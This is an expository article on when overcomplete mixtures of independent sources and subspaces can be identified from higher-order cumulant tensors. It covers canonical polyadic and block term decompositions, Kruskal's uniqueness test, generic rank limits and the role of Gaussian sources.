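# Block term tensor decompositions and the identifiability of overcomplete subspace mixtures

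## Mixtures with more sources than measurements

Blind source separation is the problem of recovering source signals, or the proportions in which they were mixed, when only the mixed signals are observed. Eriksson (2004), in *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation*, illustrates it with three people talking in front of three microphones. Each microphone picks up all three voices, in proportions that depend on its position, and the task is to recover the individual voices. The usual approach is to assume that the sources are statistically independent, and the method based on that assumption is independent component analysis (ICA).

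Sources often outnumber sensors. In *Blind Identification of Overcomplete MixturEs of sources (BIOME)*, Albera, Ferréol and colleagues (2004) give the example of a high-frequency radio receiver, which can pick up more transmitters than it has antennas. This happens more often as the reception band widens. Such a mixture is called underdetermined or overcomplete. A similar problem arises in the study of neural networks. A layer's activations form a vector of limited length, and many researchers suspect that this vector represents far more features than it has dimensions, with some features spanning several dimensions each. Anyone who extracts such features needs to know whether the activations determine them or whether a different set would fit equally well.

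### The two models

Write $x$ for a vector of $n$ measurements taken at one moment and $s = (s_1, \dots, s_R)$ for $R$ hidden random quantities, the sources. The basic model is

$$x = As = s_1 a_1 + s_2 a_2 + \dots + s_R a_R .$$

The mixing matrix $A$ has $n$ rows and $R$ columns. It stays fixed across observations, while the sources $s_j$ vary. Column $a_j$ is the direction in which source $j$ moves the measurements. ICA assumes that the sources are independent. The model is overcomplete when $R > n$.

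A source may also have several dimensions. In the subspace version,

$$x = A_1 s_1 + A_2 s_2 + \dots + A_R s_R ,$$

each $s_r$ is itself a vector of $L$ random numbers and each $A_r$ is a block of $L$ columns, so that source $r$ moves the measurements within an $L$-dimensional subspace. Independence holds between the vectors $s_1, \dots, s_R$, and the numbers inside one vector may depend on each other. Finding the blocks is independent subspace analysis (ISA). The model is overcomplete when $RL > n$, and $L = 1$ gives back the basic model.

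Two dependent coordinates may still be a mixture of two independent scalar sources, because a change of basis can remove the dependence. Suppose a pair is equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. Its coordinates are dependent, since exactly one of them is zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the four points at the corners of a square, where the new coordinates are independent and each takes two equally likely values. A point uniformly distributed on a circle has no such axes. Theis, in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, calls a source irreducible when no change of basis splits off an independent part. Only irreducible sources are worth looking for as subspaces, since a reducible two-dimensional source can be recovered as two scalar sources.

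### Recovering the mixing without recovering the sources

The smallest overcomplete example has two measurements and three sources:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_1 = s_1 + s_3, \quad x_2 = s_2 + s_3 .$$

Adding any number to $s_1$ and $s_2$ and subtracting it from $s_3$ leaves both measurements unchanged, so even someone who knows $A$ exactly cannot undo the mixing by matrix algebra. Comon and De Lathauwer (2009), in the *Handbook of Blind Source Separation, Independent Component Analysis and Applications*, state that $A$ has no left inverse when it has more columns than rows, meaning that no matrix $W$ satisfies $WA = I$.

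One can still guess the sources by choosing the most probable cause of the measurement. Suppose each source is zero with probability $1 - p$ and otherwise $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The measurement $(1,1)$ then has two possible causes, $s = (0,0,1)$ and $s = (1,1,0)$. At $p = 0.1$ the single active source is 18 times as likely as the pair, so guessing it is correct 18 times in 19. At $p = 0.5$ it is only twice as likely. This method requires knowing the source distribution as well as $A$, and some of its guesses will always be wrong.

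The matrix is easier to identify than the sources, because every observation depends on the same $A$. In the sparse example at $p = 0.1$, exactly one source is active in about nine of every ten observations that have any activity, and each of those observations lies on the line through one of the columns. With enough observations, a plot shows the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ clearly. Identifying $A$ does not require sparsity, however. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, quote a 2004 theorem of Eriksson and Koivunen that if no source is Gaussian, the distribution of $x$ determines $A$, up to the order and scale of its columns, exactly when no two columns are collinear.

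A mixing matrix with this property is identifiable. Identifiability assumes unlimited data and is relative to the information used. A matrix can be identifiable from the full distribution of $x$ but not from a particular statistic of it, and much of what follows depends on this distinction.

Even when $A$ is known, the measurements may not determine the distribution of each source. An example in Comon and De Lathauwer's chapter has four non-Gaussian sources whose columns in $A$ are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be independent Gaussians of equal variance. Adding $2b_1$ to the first source and $2b_2$ to the second gives the same measurements as adding $b_1 + b_2$ to the third and $b_1 - b_2$ to the fourth. The sources remain independent in both cases, so we can't tell from the measurements which pair contains the added Gaussian terms.

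### Why covariance is not enough

The covariance matrix of $x$ is not enough to determine $A$. If the sources are uncorrelated with variance 1, the covariance is $AA^{\mathsf T}$. Any orthogonal matrix $Q$, such as a rotation, satisfies $QQ^{\mathsf T} = I$, so $(AQ)(AQ)^{\mathsf T} = AA^{\mathsf T}$ and $AQ$ fits the covariance as well as $A$ does.

When $R = n$, we can whiten the data by applying a linear map that makes the measurements uncorrelated with variance 1. The unknown mixing matrix then becomes orthogonal, which reduces its unknowns from $n^2$ to $n(n-1)/2$. Principal component analysis (PCA) leaves these remaining unknowns undetermined. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle explain in *An introduction to independent component analysis* that independence, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation, removes this rotational freedom.

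Whitening helps less in the overcomplete case. Albera and colleagues note that it cannot make the mixing matrix's columns orthonormal when they outnumber the measurements, since at most $n$ vectors in $n$ dimensions can be mutually perpendicular. Standard ICA algorithms that begin by whitening therefore cannot identify an overcomplete mixture.

For the 2-by-3 matrix above, one rival is

$$C = \frac{1}{\sqrt 3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

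Both $AA^{\mathsf T}$ and $CC^{\mathsf T}$ have 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, so covariance data cannot rule out $C$, even though its three columns point in entirely different directions from those of $A$. If the sources were Gaussian, no other statistic of the measurements could rule it out either, because the mean and covariance determine a Gaussian distribution.

### Cumulants

Higher-order statistics can resolve this ambiguity, and cumulants are a convenient choice. For a scalar random variable $s$, the moment generating function is $M(t) = \mathbb E[e^{ts}]$, and the $d$-th cumulant $\kappa_d(s)$ is the $d$-th derivative of $K(t) = \log M(t)$ at $t = 0$. The first two cumulants are the mean and the variance.

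The logarithm makes cumulants additive over independent variables. If $s$ and $s'$ are independent, then $\mathbb E[e^{t(s+s')}]$ is the product of their generating functions, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and each cumulant of $s + s'$ is the sum of the corresponding cumulants of $s$ and $s'$. Moments are not additive in general. For variables with mean zero, the fourth moment of $s + s'$ contains the extra term $6\,\mathbb E[s^2]\,\mathbb E[s'^2]$.

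For the sparse plus-or-minus-one source the calculation is short. Here

$$M(t) = 1 - p + p\cosh t = 1 + p\left(\frac{t^2}{2} + \frac{t^4}{24} + \dots\right),$$

and taking the logarithm with $\log(1+u) = u - u^2/2 + \dots$ gives

$$K(t) = p\,\frac{t^2}{2} + (p - 3p^2)\,\frac{t^4}{24} + \dots$$

The second cumulant is therefore $p$ and the fourth is $p - 3p^2$. At $p = 0.1$ these are 0.1 and 0.07. The odd cumulants are zero by symmetry. The fourth cumulant is also zero at $p = 1/3$, so a method that uses only fourth-order cumulants would miss such a source, even though it is not Gaussian. The sixth cumulant, $p - 15p^2 + 30p^3$, is $-2/9$ at $p = 1/3$.

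For a Gaussian, $K(t)$ is a polynomial of degree two and every cumulant above the second vanishes. Marcinkiewicz proved in 1938 that no other distribution has a polynomial $K(t)$. Because a Gaussian's higher cumulants vanish, adding Gaussian noise to the measurements changes their covariance but not their higher cumulants, even if the noise is correlated between sensors. For the same reason, cumulants above order two contain no information about a Gaussian source.

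For a vector $x$ of $n$ measurements, the order-$d$ cumulants are the $d$-th partial derivatives of $K_x(t) = \log \mathbb E[e^{t^{\mathsf T}x}]$ at $t = 0$. Each cumulant has $d$ indices running from 1 to $n$, so together they form an array with $d$ indices, called a tensor of order $d$. A vector is a tensor of order one, and a matrix is a tensor of order two. The cumulant tensor is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter.

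Its form under the ICA model follows in two steps. Substituting $x = As$ and using independence,

$$K_x(t) = \log \mathbb E\left[e^{\sum_j (a_j^{\mathsf T} t)\, s_j}\right] = \sum_{j=1}^{R} K_{s_j}(a_j^{\mathsf T} t).$$

Differentiating $d$ times brings down one entry of $a_j$ for each derivative, and setting $t = 0$ leaves

$$\kappa_d(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{R} \lambda_j\, a_j^{\otimes d}, \qquad \lambda_j = \kappa_d(s_j).$$

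The entry of $a_j^{\otimes d}$ at position $(i_1, \dots, i_d)$ is the product of entries $i_1, \dots, i_d$ of $a_j$. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, derive the same formula from the fact that independent sources have a diagonal cumulant tensor, with the $\lambda_j$ on the diagonal.

### Rank-one terms and block terms

A tensor has rank one when it is an outer product of vectors, meaning each of its entries is a product of one entry from each vector. Every $a_j^{\otimes d}$ has rank one. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one terms that add up to it, and a sum with that many terms is a canonical polyadic decomposition (CPD). If the cumulant tensor of $x$ has only one CPD, and its terms are the $\lambda_j a_j^{\otimes d}$, then computing that CPD gives the columns of $A$.

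Matrices never have this kind of uniqueness above rank one, which is the rotation problem in another guise. Tensors of order three and up can have it, but whether they do depends on their size, their order and the number of terms. With three sparse sources at $p = 0.1$, the first entry of the fourth-order cumulant under $A$ is $0.07 \times (1 + 0 + 1) = 0.14$. Under the rival $C$ it is $0.07 \times (1 + 16 + 1)/9$, which is also 0.14. All the other entries agree too. An algebraic identity lies behind this:

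$$t_1^4 + t_2^4 + (t_1 + t_2)^4 = 2\,(t_1^2 + t_1 t_2 + t_2^2)^2 .$$

The left side encodes the fourth-order tensor of this mixture, and the right side is half the square of the expression that encodes $AA^{\mathsf T}$. So when the sources have the same distribution, the fourth-order cumulant gives no information about $A$ beyond what the covariance gives. This matrix is an especially bad case, but the fourth-order tensor would not determine any other three columns in the plane either, since it has five distinct entries and the columns have six.

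The sixth-order cumulant tensor distinguishes $A$ from $C$. The sixth cumulant of each source is $-0.02$, and the first entry of the tensor is $-0.04$ under $A$ and about $-0.049$ under $C$. More generally, two different sets of three columns cannot produce the same tensor, because the sixth powers of up to seven vectors in the plane are linearly independent when no two of the vectors are collinear.

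The coincidence at order four occurs because, after whitening, the three columns of $A$ lie along lines 60 degrees apart. Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, study the general case of two measurements and $R$ equally spaced columns. The covariance is the identity at every rotation of the columns, and no cumulant of order below $2R$ depends on the rotation. For the non-Gaussian source distribution they use, the full distribution of $x$ still identifies the rotation up to the column spacing. But the number of observations needed for a fixed relative accuracy grows exponentially with $R$, so identifiability does not guarantee that a realistic dataset is large enough.

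Describing subspace sources requires a second notion of rank, the multilinear rank. A tensor can be unfolded into a matrix along any of its indices. For example, a 4-by-5-by-6 array unfolds into a 4-by-30, 5-by-24 or 6-by-20 matrix. The multilinear rank is the list of these matrices' ranks. A matrix has two unfoldings, itself and its transpose, and their ranks both equal the smallest number of rank-one terms that sum to the matrix. For higher-order tensors, these numbers can differ. In *Tucker Compression, Parallel Factor Analysis and Block Term Decompositions*, De Lathauwer describes multilinear rank and the number of rank-one terms as the two best-known generalisations of matrix rank.

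Cumulants still add when the sources are vectors. Source $r$ contributes its own $L \times \dots \times L$ cumulant tensor, which is multiplied by $A_r$ along each index to give its contribution in the measurements. The columns of every unfolding of that contribution lie in the column space of $A_r$, so its multilinear rank is at most $L$ along each index, regardless of $n$. A block term decomposition expresses a tensor as a sum of terms of low multilinear rank, each of which can represent a whole subspace.

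A CPD of the same tensor always exists, but it can be misleading. For example, a single two-dimensional source might be zero with probability $10/13$ and otherwise uniformly distributed on a circle of radius $\sqrt{13/15}$. If it is mixed by any 2-by-2 matrix $M$ with $MM^{\mathsf T} = AA^{\mathsf T}$, the result has the same covariance and fourth-order cumulant as the mixture of the three sparse sources at $p = 0.1$. A fourth-order CPD would therefore give three directions in both cases, but for the circular source they would be meaningless, because a rotated set of three would fit equally well.

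### Ambiguities that always remain

No statistic of $x$ can determine $A$ completely, because $x$ does not change if one doubles a column of $A$ and halves its source, flips the signs of both, or renumbers the sources. At best, one can recover the set of lines through the origin that the columns span. For subspace sources, one can replace $A_r$ by $A_r G$ and $s_r$ by $G^{-1}s_r$ for any invertible $L$-by-$L$ matrix $G$ without changing $x$, so only the subspace spanned by each block's columns is meaningful, not the individual columns. The numbering of the subspaces is again arbitrary. Cardoso (1998), in *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, reached the subspace model by restating ICA as a search for one-dimensional subspaces, a form in which its answer is unique, and then allowing higher dimensions.

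Collinear columns create another ambiguity. If $a_2$ is a multiple of $a_1$, the two sources enter $x$ only through a single weighted sum, and their independence is not enough to separate them. A property is generic when it holds for all parameter values outside a set of probability zero. Non-collinearity is generic in two or more dimensions, because two columns drawn at random from a continuous distribution are almost surely not collinear. A generic theorem covers such random draws, but it does not establish whether a given matrix, especially a structured one, belongs to the exceptional set.

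Gaussian sources are the remaining obstacle. Two independent Gaussians of equal variance stay independent under any rotation, so no data can determine their two columns of $A$. Comon (1994) proves in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* that a square, invertible $A$ is identifiable, up to order and scale, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Theis proves a counterpart for subspaces, also with invertible mixing. Any random vector with finite covariance splits into irreducible independent parts in only one way, apart from reordering parts of equal size and changing basis inside each part, with all the Gaussian components counted together as one part.

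Comon's condition is too weak when the mixture is overcomplete, as Wang and Seigal show with the same 2-by-3 matrix. When only the third source is Gaussian, one can replace its column $(1,1)$ by $(1,2)$, shift some Gaussian variation between the sources, and obtain the same distribution of measurements. The columns of the two non-Gaussian sources stay the same, but the third can change because a Gaussian source affects only the covariance, where the other two sources can compensate. Their general criterion is that no linear combination of the matrices $a_j a_j^{\mathsf T}$ may equal $bb^{\mathsf T}$ for a new direction $b$. This matrix violates it because $-a_1a_1^{\mathsf T} + 2a_2a_2^{\mathsf T} + 2a_3a_3^{\mathsf T} = bb^{\mathsf T}$ for $b = (1,2)$.

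### From single directions to blocks

Albera and colleagues date the first paper on separation by higher-order statistics to 1985. Cardoso (1991), in *Super-symmetric decomposition of the fourth-order cumulant tensor*, used the symmetries of that tensor to identify more sources than sensors, three years before Comon published the standard theorem for the square case. Cardoso's multidimensional version followed in 1998. De Lathauwer, Castaing and Cardoso (2007), in *Fourth-Order Cumulant-Based Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures*, gave two techniques for the overcomplete problem that allow a number of scalar sources roughly quadratic in the number of measurements. De Lathauwer (2008), in *Decompositions of a Higher-Order Tensor in Block Terms*, defined decompositions whose terms are smaller blocks rather than single directions, and derived conditions under which they are unique.

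## How many single directions cumulants can determine

The full distribution of $x$ can determine any number of one-dimensional sources, as long as none is Gaussian. A single cumulant tensor has finitely many entries, so it can determine sources only up to a limit, which grows with the number of measurements and the order of the tensor. For ten measurements and order four, the limit is 71 sources.

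### The full distribution

Eriksson and Koivunen proved in 2004 that $A$ is identifiable for any number of sources when no source is Gaussian and no two columns are collinear. Eriksson's thesis, which contains this work, also removes an earlier requirement of finite second moments for separating the sources. Eriksson and Koivunen extended the theory to complex-valued signals in *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models*.

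The proof uses the second characteristic function, $\psi_x(u) = \log \mathbb E[e^{i u^{\mathsf T}x}]$. This is the cumulant generating function with an imaginary argument, and it has the advantage of existing near $u = 0$ for every distribution, including those without finite cumulants. Like the cumulant generating function, it splits into one function per source when the sources are independent:

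$$\psi_x(u) = \sum_{j=1}^{R} \psi_{s_j}(a_j^{\mathsf T}u).$$

Suppose a second model $x = Bz$, with independent sources $z_k$ and non-collinear columns $b_k$, gives the same distribution. Then, for all $u$ near zero,

$$\sum_j \psi_{s_j}(a_j^{\mathsf T}u) - \sum_k \psi_{z_k}(b_k^{\mathsf T}u) = 0 .$$

Suppose $a_1$ is not collinear with any column of $B$, and take any other direction $c$ that appears in this equation. Some vector $h$ is perpendicular to $c$ but not to $a_1$. Replacing $u$ by $u + h$ and subtracting the original equation cancels the term for $c$, which the shift does not change, and turns each remaining term into a difference between two values of the same function. Repeating this for every other direction leaves only a repeated difference of $\psi_{s_1}$, which must equal zero for all small shifts. A continuous function with this property must be a polynomial. By Marcinkiewicz's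 theorem, $s_1$ is then Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption that it is not. So $a_1$ is a multiple of some column of $B$, and the same argument applies to every other column of either matrix.

In the *Handbook of Blind Source Separation, Independent Component Analysis and Applications*, Comon and De Lathauwer prove the Darmois–Skitovich theorem using a version of this argument for two measurements. By this theorem, if two linear combinations of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. Comon's result for square mixtures depends on this theorem.

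Because the argument treats one non-Gaussian source at a time, it still works when some of the other sources are Gaussian. The general theorem in the handbook chapter uses the model $x = A_1 s_1 + A_2 s_2$, where $s_1$ contains the non-Gaussian sources and $s_2$ the Gaussian ones. The distribution always determines $A_1$, but not necessarily $A_2$.

### One Gaussian source

Identifiability always fails with two or more Gaussian sources, so the open case was exactly one Gaussian source. Wang and Seigal settled it with the criterion introduced earlier, which requires the span of the matrices $a_j a_j^{\mathsf T}$ to contain no other rank-one matrix $bb^{\mathsf T}$. They compare $A$ only with alternatives that have the same number of Gaussian sources and no more columns than $A$. Without this restriction, every overcomplete matrix would have an alternative for some source distributions, because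 one can turn the Gaussian parts of two sources into two new sources along other directions.

To see why the criterion is sufficient, let $a_R$ be the Gaussian source's column. A rival model must share all the other columns, so it can differ only in having some $b$ in place of $a_R$. Scale both Gaussian sources to variance 1, and write $r_j$ for the rival's sources. Equating the two second characteristic functions gives

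$$\sum_{j<R} (\psi_{s_j} - \psi_{r_j})(a_j^{\mathsf T}u) - \tfrac12 (a_R^{\mathsf T}u)^2 + \tfrac12 (b^{\mathsf T}u)^2 = 0 .$$

A lemma of Kagan, Linnik and Rao makes each difference $\psi_{s_j} - \psi_{r_j}$ a polynomial near zero. The terms of degree two then give

$$bb^{\mathsf T} = a_R a_R^{\mathsf T} + \sum_{j<R} \lambda_j\, a_j a_j^{\mathsf T}$$

for some numbers $\lambda_j$. If the criterion holds, $b$ must be collinear with a column of $A$, and the only one the rival has not already used is $a_R$.

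When the criterion fails, the same equation shows how to build a second model with the same cumulants. For each nonzero $\lambda_j$, we add an independent Gaussian of variance $|\lambda_j|$ to source $j$, in the model with $a_R$ if $\lambda_j$ is positive and in the model with $b$ if it is negative. The covariances then agree, and so do all the higher-order cumulants, because Gaussians contribute nothing to them.

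For the earlier 2-by-3 matrix, which fails the criterion with $b = (1,2)$, Wang and Seigal write out both models explicitly. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be exponential variables and $g_1$ and $g_2$ standard Gaussians, all independent. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} e_1 \\ e_2 - g_1 + g_2 \\ g_1 + g_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} e_1 + g_1 + g_2 \\ e_2 + 2g_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} e_1 + g_1 \\ e_2 \\ g_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

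The sources on the right are clearly independent. Those on the left are too, because $g_2 - g_1$ and $g_1 + g_2$ are uncorrelated Gaussians. The two models cannot be distinguished from any amount of data, even though the column of the third source, the only Gaussian one in each model, is $(1,1)$ in one and $(1,2)$ in the other.

The example works because the second source on the left contains a Gaussian part that one can move elsewhere. If both non-Gaussian sources took only finitely many values, they would have no such part, and another representation could only add Gaussian variance to them. Then $a_3a_3^{\mathsf T}$ would have to equal a positive multiple of $bb^{\mathsf T}$ plus non-negative multiples of $a_1a_1^{\mathsf T}$ and $a_2a_2^{\mathsf T}$, which is impossible for a rank-one matrix unless $b$ is collinear with $a_3$. So when a matrix is non-identifiable, identifiability fails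 for some source distributions, but not necessarily for all.

Wang and Seigal also give an overcomplete matrix that passes. It has four measurements and six columns: the four coordinate vectors, $(1,1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,1)$. They check it by computer algebra, but a hand check is short. If $bb^{\mathsf T}$ lies in the span, its off-diagonal entries must satisfy

$$b_1b_4 = 0, \quad b_1b_2 = b_1b_3 = \lambda_5, \quad b_2b_4 = b_3b_4 = \lambda_6, \quad b_2b_3 = \lambda_5 + \lambda_6 .$$

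Either $b_1$ or $b_4$ is zero. If $b_4 = 0$, then $\lambda_6 = 0$ and the products $b_1b_2$, $b_1b_3$ and $b_2b_3$ are all equal. Then either $b_1 = b_2 = b_3$ or at most one of the three is nonzero, so $b$ is a multiple of $(1,1,1,0)$ or of a coordinate vector. The case $b_1 = 0$ follows by symmetry.

For larger matrices, the check requires solving a system of quadratic equations in the entries of $b$. No polynomial-time algorithm is known, and the running time of the usual methods grows at least exponentially with $n$. In practice, one has to rely on a count that holds for generic matrices.

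### The threshold for generic mixing matrices

For one Gaussian source, Wang and Seigal prove that a generic matrix is identifiable when

$$R \le \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

and that it is not when $R$ exceeds this number by two or more. The threshold comes from a count of dimensions. Symmetric $n$-by-$n$ matrices form a space of dimension $n(n+1)/2$. The $R$ matrices $a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$ span an $R$-dimensional subspace of it, and the rank-one matrices form a curved set of dimension $n$. Once $R + n$ exceeds $n(n+1)/2$, the span is usually too large to avoid the other rank-one matrices.

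The borderline is $R = n(n-1)/2 + 1$. There the span contains exactly $2^{n-1}$ rank-one matrices up to scale, including complex ones, and $R$ of them come from the known columns. For $n = 2$ and $n = 3$ there are no others, so the two and four columns are still identifiable. For $n = 4$ there are eight rank-one matrices and seven columns. The extra matrix must be real, because non-real solutions of real equations come in conjugate pairs, so identifiability fails. For $n = 6$ there are 32 rank-one matrices and 16 columns, and the 16 extra matrices may all be non-real, or some may be real. In general, for $n \geq 4$, identifiability fails at the borderline if $n \equiv 0$ or $1 \pmod 4$. If $n \equiv 2$ or $3 \pmod 4$, it can hold or fail, each with positive probability.

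The threshold is 45 for $n = 10$ and 294,528 for $n = 768$. Above the threshold, the distribution still determines every non-Gaussian column, however many there are, but not the Gaussian source's column.

Structured matrices can differ from generic ones in identifiability. Wang and Seigal show that a matrix with three columns in one plane is not identifiable, even when $R$ is far below the threshold, because the span of those columns' matrices $a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$ contains $bb^{\mathsf T}$ for every $b$ in the plane. However, identifiable real matrices exist for every number of columns up to $2^{n-1}$. One of their examples has four measurements and eight columns, although a generic matrix of that size is not identifiable.

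Below the threshold, the covariance and the fourth-order cumulant tensor are enough in principle to recover a generic $A$, provided that every non-Gaussian source has a nonzero fourth cumulant. The fourth-order tensor gives the non-Gaussian columns $a_j$. The next step is to look for a further rank-one matrix in the span of the covariance and the matrices $a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$. Wang and Seigal tested this on exact cumulants of random mixtures with six to nine measurements, with 1,000 trials for each size. The average error was low up to the threshold and rose beyond it, though for six and seven measurements it already rose slightly at the borderline.

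They also applied the method to image patches of 49 pixels, with $R = 114$. They split the patches into two halves of 400,000 and ran the method on each. The two sets of columns looked alike, and the cosine similarity of the two Gaussian columns was 0.99. This agreement is evidence that the result is stable, but weaker evidence that the patches are mixtures of 114 independent sources, since fitting a wrong model can also produce the same result twice.

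### Kruskal's condition for a single tensor

Suppose we know only the order-$d$ cumulant tensor $\sum_j \lambda_j a_j^{\otimes d}$, and every source's cumulant $\lambda_j$ is nonzero. Whether this tensor determines the columns of $A$ then depends on whether its CPD is unique.

Joseph Kruskal found the best-known test for uniqueness in the 1970s while studying how many arithmetic operations matrix multiplication requires. The test uses the k-rank of a matrix, which is the largest number $k$ such that every set of $k$ columns is linearly independent. The ordinary rank requires only one independent set of that size. For example, the matrix with columns $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$ has rank 3 but k-rank 2, because its first, second and fourth columns lie in one plane.

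The *Handbook of Blind Source Separation, Independent Component Analysis and Applications* gives the extension to any order. For a cumulant tensor, where the same matrix $A$ appears along every index, the CPD is unique if

$$2R + d - 1 \le d\,k_A ,$$

where $k_A$ is the k-rank of $A$. A generic matrix with at least as many columns as rows has $k_A = n$. With ten measurements the condition therefore allows 14 sources at order three and 18 at order four.

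In the plane, columns no two of which are collinear always have k-rank 2, so the condition becomes $d \ge 2R - 1$. The three columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ fail it at order four, where a different mixture had the same tensor, and satisfy it at order six, where the two tensors differed. Each further column in the plane raises the required order by two, so a thousand columns need a cumulant of order 1,999. The full distribution also determines those columns, but only through statistics that nobody could estimate in practice.

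Grouping indices can often strengthen the test. Treating each pair of indices as a single index turns a sixth-order tensor into a third-order one, whose terms contain the vectors $a_j \otimes a_j$ instead of $a_j$. These vectors have $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries, so their k-rank can be much higher. For ten measurements, the condition becomes $2R + 2 \le 3 \times 55$ when $R$ is at least 55, which raises the limit at order six from 27 sources to 81. Grouping does not help at order four, where the limit stays at 18.

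Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2016), in *Effective Criteria for Specific Identifiability of Tensors and Forms*, prove that the grouped Kruskal test succeeds for almost every tensor within its range. They also explain that this range usually ends well below the true limit because, after grouping, the test treats $a_j \otimes a_j$ as an arbitrary vector of its length. This discards much of the structure that makes the decomposition unique, so a tensor that fails the test may still have a unique decomposition.

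### Counting the entries

A higher limit comes from comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. A symmetric tensor of order $d$ on $n$ measurements has

$$\binom{n+d-1}{d}$$

distinct entries. A rank-one term has $n$ unknowns, if one absorbs the weight $\lambda_j$ into the length of $a_j$. A sum of $R$ terms can match almost every tensor only if $Rn$ is at least the number of entries. So the generic rank should be this number divided by $n$ and rounded up.

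The count is only a heuristic, as Bernardi, Carlini and colleagues (2018) show with matrices in *The Hitchhiker Guide to: Secant Varieties and Tensor Decomposition*. A symmetric 3-by-3 matrix has six distinct entries, which suggests a generic rank of two, but almost every such matrix has rank three. In 1995 Alexander and Hirschowitz proved that the count is correct for every order above two, except for order four with three, four or five measurements and order three with five measurements. In these cases the generic rank is one higher than the count.

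Uniqueness needs a further theorem. When the number of unknowns is smaller than the number of equations, one expects a tensor to have finitely many decompositions, but finitely many could still mean two. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2015), in *On Generic Identifiability of Symmetric Tensors of Subgeneric Rank*, completed the proof that there is normally just one. For $d \ge 3$, a generic sum of $R$ terms has a unique decomposition whenever

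$$R < \frac{1}{n}\binom{n+d-1}{d},$$

with three exceptions, each of which has exactly two decompositions:

- order six, three measurements and nine terms
- order four, four measurements and eight terms
- order three, six measurements and nine terms

The exceptions share a geometric cause. Each column can be treated as a point in projective space, where only its direction matters. A single elliptic curve passes through all these points and also contains a second set of points that gives the same tensor. Earlier work had settled orders four and above, and the 2015 proof covers the remaining case of order three. Some published statements of the theorem omitted the third exception. Vannieuwenhoven found it independently in a computer search, and the proof shows that there are no others.

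For ten measurements at order four, the tensor has $\binom{13}{4} = 715$ distinct entries. Dividing by ten gives 71.5, so the generic rank is 72 and the decomposition is generically unique for up to 71 directions. For $n = 768$, the tensor has about 14.6 billion distinct entries and the limit is about 19.0 million directions, but Kruskal's condition guarantees uniqueness only up to 1,534. The next table gives these limits at three orders, using the best grouping of indices for Kruskal's condition.

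| Order | Distinct entries, $n=10$ | Kruskal limit, $n=10$ | Generic limit, $n=10$ | Generic limit, $n=768$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 220 | 14 | 21 | 98,688 |
| 4 | 715 | 18 | 71 | 19,022,176 |
| 6 | 5,005 | 81 | 500 | about 378 billion |

For large $n$, the generic limit is close to $n^{d-1}/d!$, so it grows as $n^2$ at order three, $n^3$ at order four and $n^5$ at order six. At order three with ten measurements, the division gives exactly 22, but the table has 21 because the theorem requires the number of terms to be strictly smaller than the limit.

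These limits assume that the tensor is known exactly. They do not guarantee that an algorithm can find the decomposition, and fourth-order methods such as FOOBI have guarantees only for smaller numbers of sources. Estimating the tensor accurately also takes many observations, which at $n = 768$ is likely to limit the number of directions to well below 19 million.

### What the generic limit does not cover

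A generic limit applies to mixing matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution, but may fail for a particular matrix. Chiantini and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately naive test that classifies a decomposition as unique if it has few enough terms. The test is right with probability one on random inputs, but it can be wrong about a particular tensor with only two terms, such as $a \otimes a \otimes a + b \otimes b \otimes a$. Both terms have the same last factor, so this tensor has the same rotational freedom as the matrix $aa^{\mathsf T} + bb^{\mathsf T}$.

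Mixing matrices can fail in a similar way. Suppose that $A$ has ten-dimensional columns, three of which lie in one plane. The fourth-order tensor does not determine these three columns, because other sets of three directions in that plane can make the same total contribution to it. This happens even if $A$ has only three columns, far fewer than 71. If none of the sources is Gaussian, the full distribution still determines all the columns, and a higher-order tensor may do so as well. Checking a candidate matrix therefore requires looking for small sets of dependent columns as well as counting the columns.

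The theorem also compares a decomposition only with others that have no more terms. Anyone can write the same tensor with more terms, so the conclusion depends on finding the smallest number that fits. Above the limit, even the smallest number is uninformative. With ten measurements, a 72-term decomposition has 720 unknowns and 715 equations, and a tensor that has one such decomposition generically has a five-dimensional family of them. With complex directions allowed, almost every symmetric fourth-order tensor of this size is a sum of 72 terms, whatever process produced the data. If a mixture has 100 sources, a 72-term fit can match its fourth-order tensor perfectly without containing any of the true directions.

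The theorem concerns complex tensors, but its uniqueness result also holds for generic real mixtures, because a second real decomposition would also be a second complex one. Real tensors, however, may have several typical ranks, each occurring with positive probability, and the complex generic rank is the smallest of them. Some real tensors on ten measurements may therefore need more than 72 real terms.

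### Gaussian noise

Suppose that the measurements are $x = As + g$, with noise $g$ independent of the sources. Gaussian noise does not change the higher cumulants, and at order four one can check this directly. For variables with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is the fourth moment minus three products of covariances. If $g$ is Gaussian with covariance matrix $C$, its fourth moments are exactly

$$\mathbb E[g_i g_j g_k g_l] = C_{ij}C_{kl} + C_{ik}C_{jl} + C_{il}C_{jk},$$

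so the subtraction leaves zero for any $C$. The cancellation is exact only for the true cumulants, and noise still makes estimates from a finite sample less accurate.

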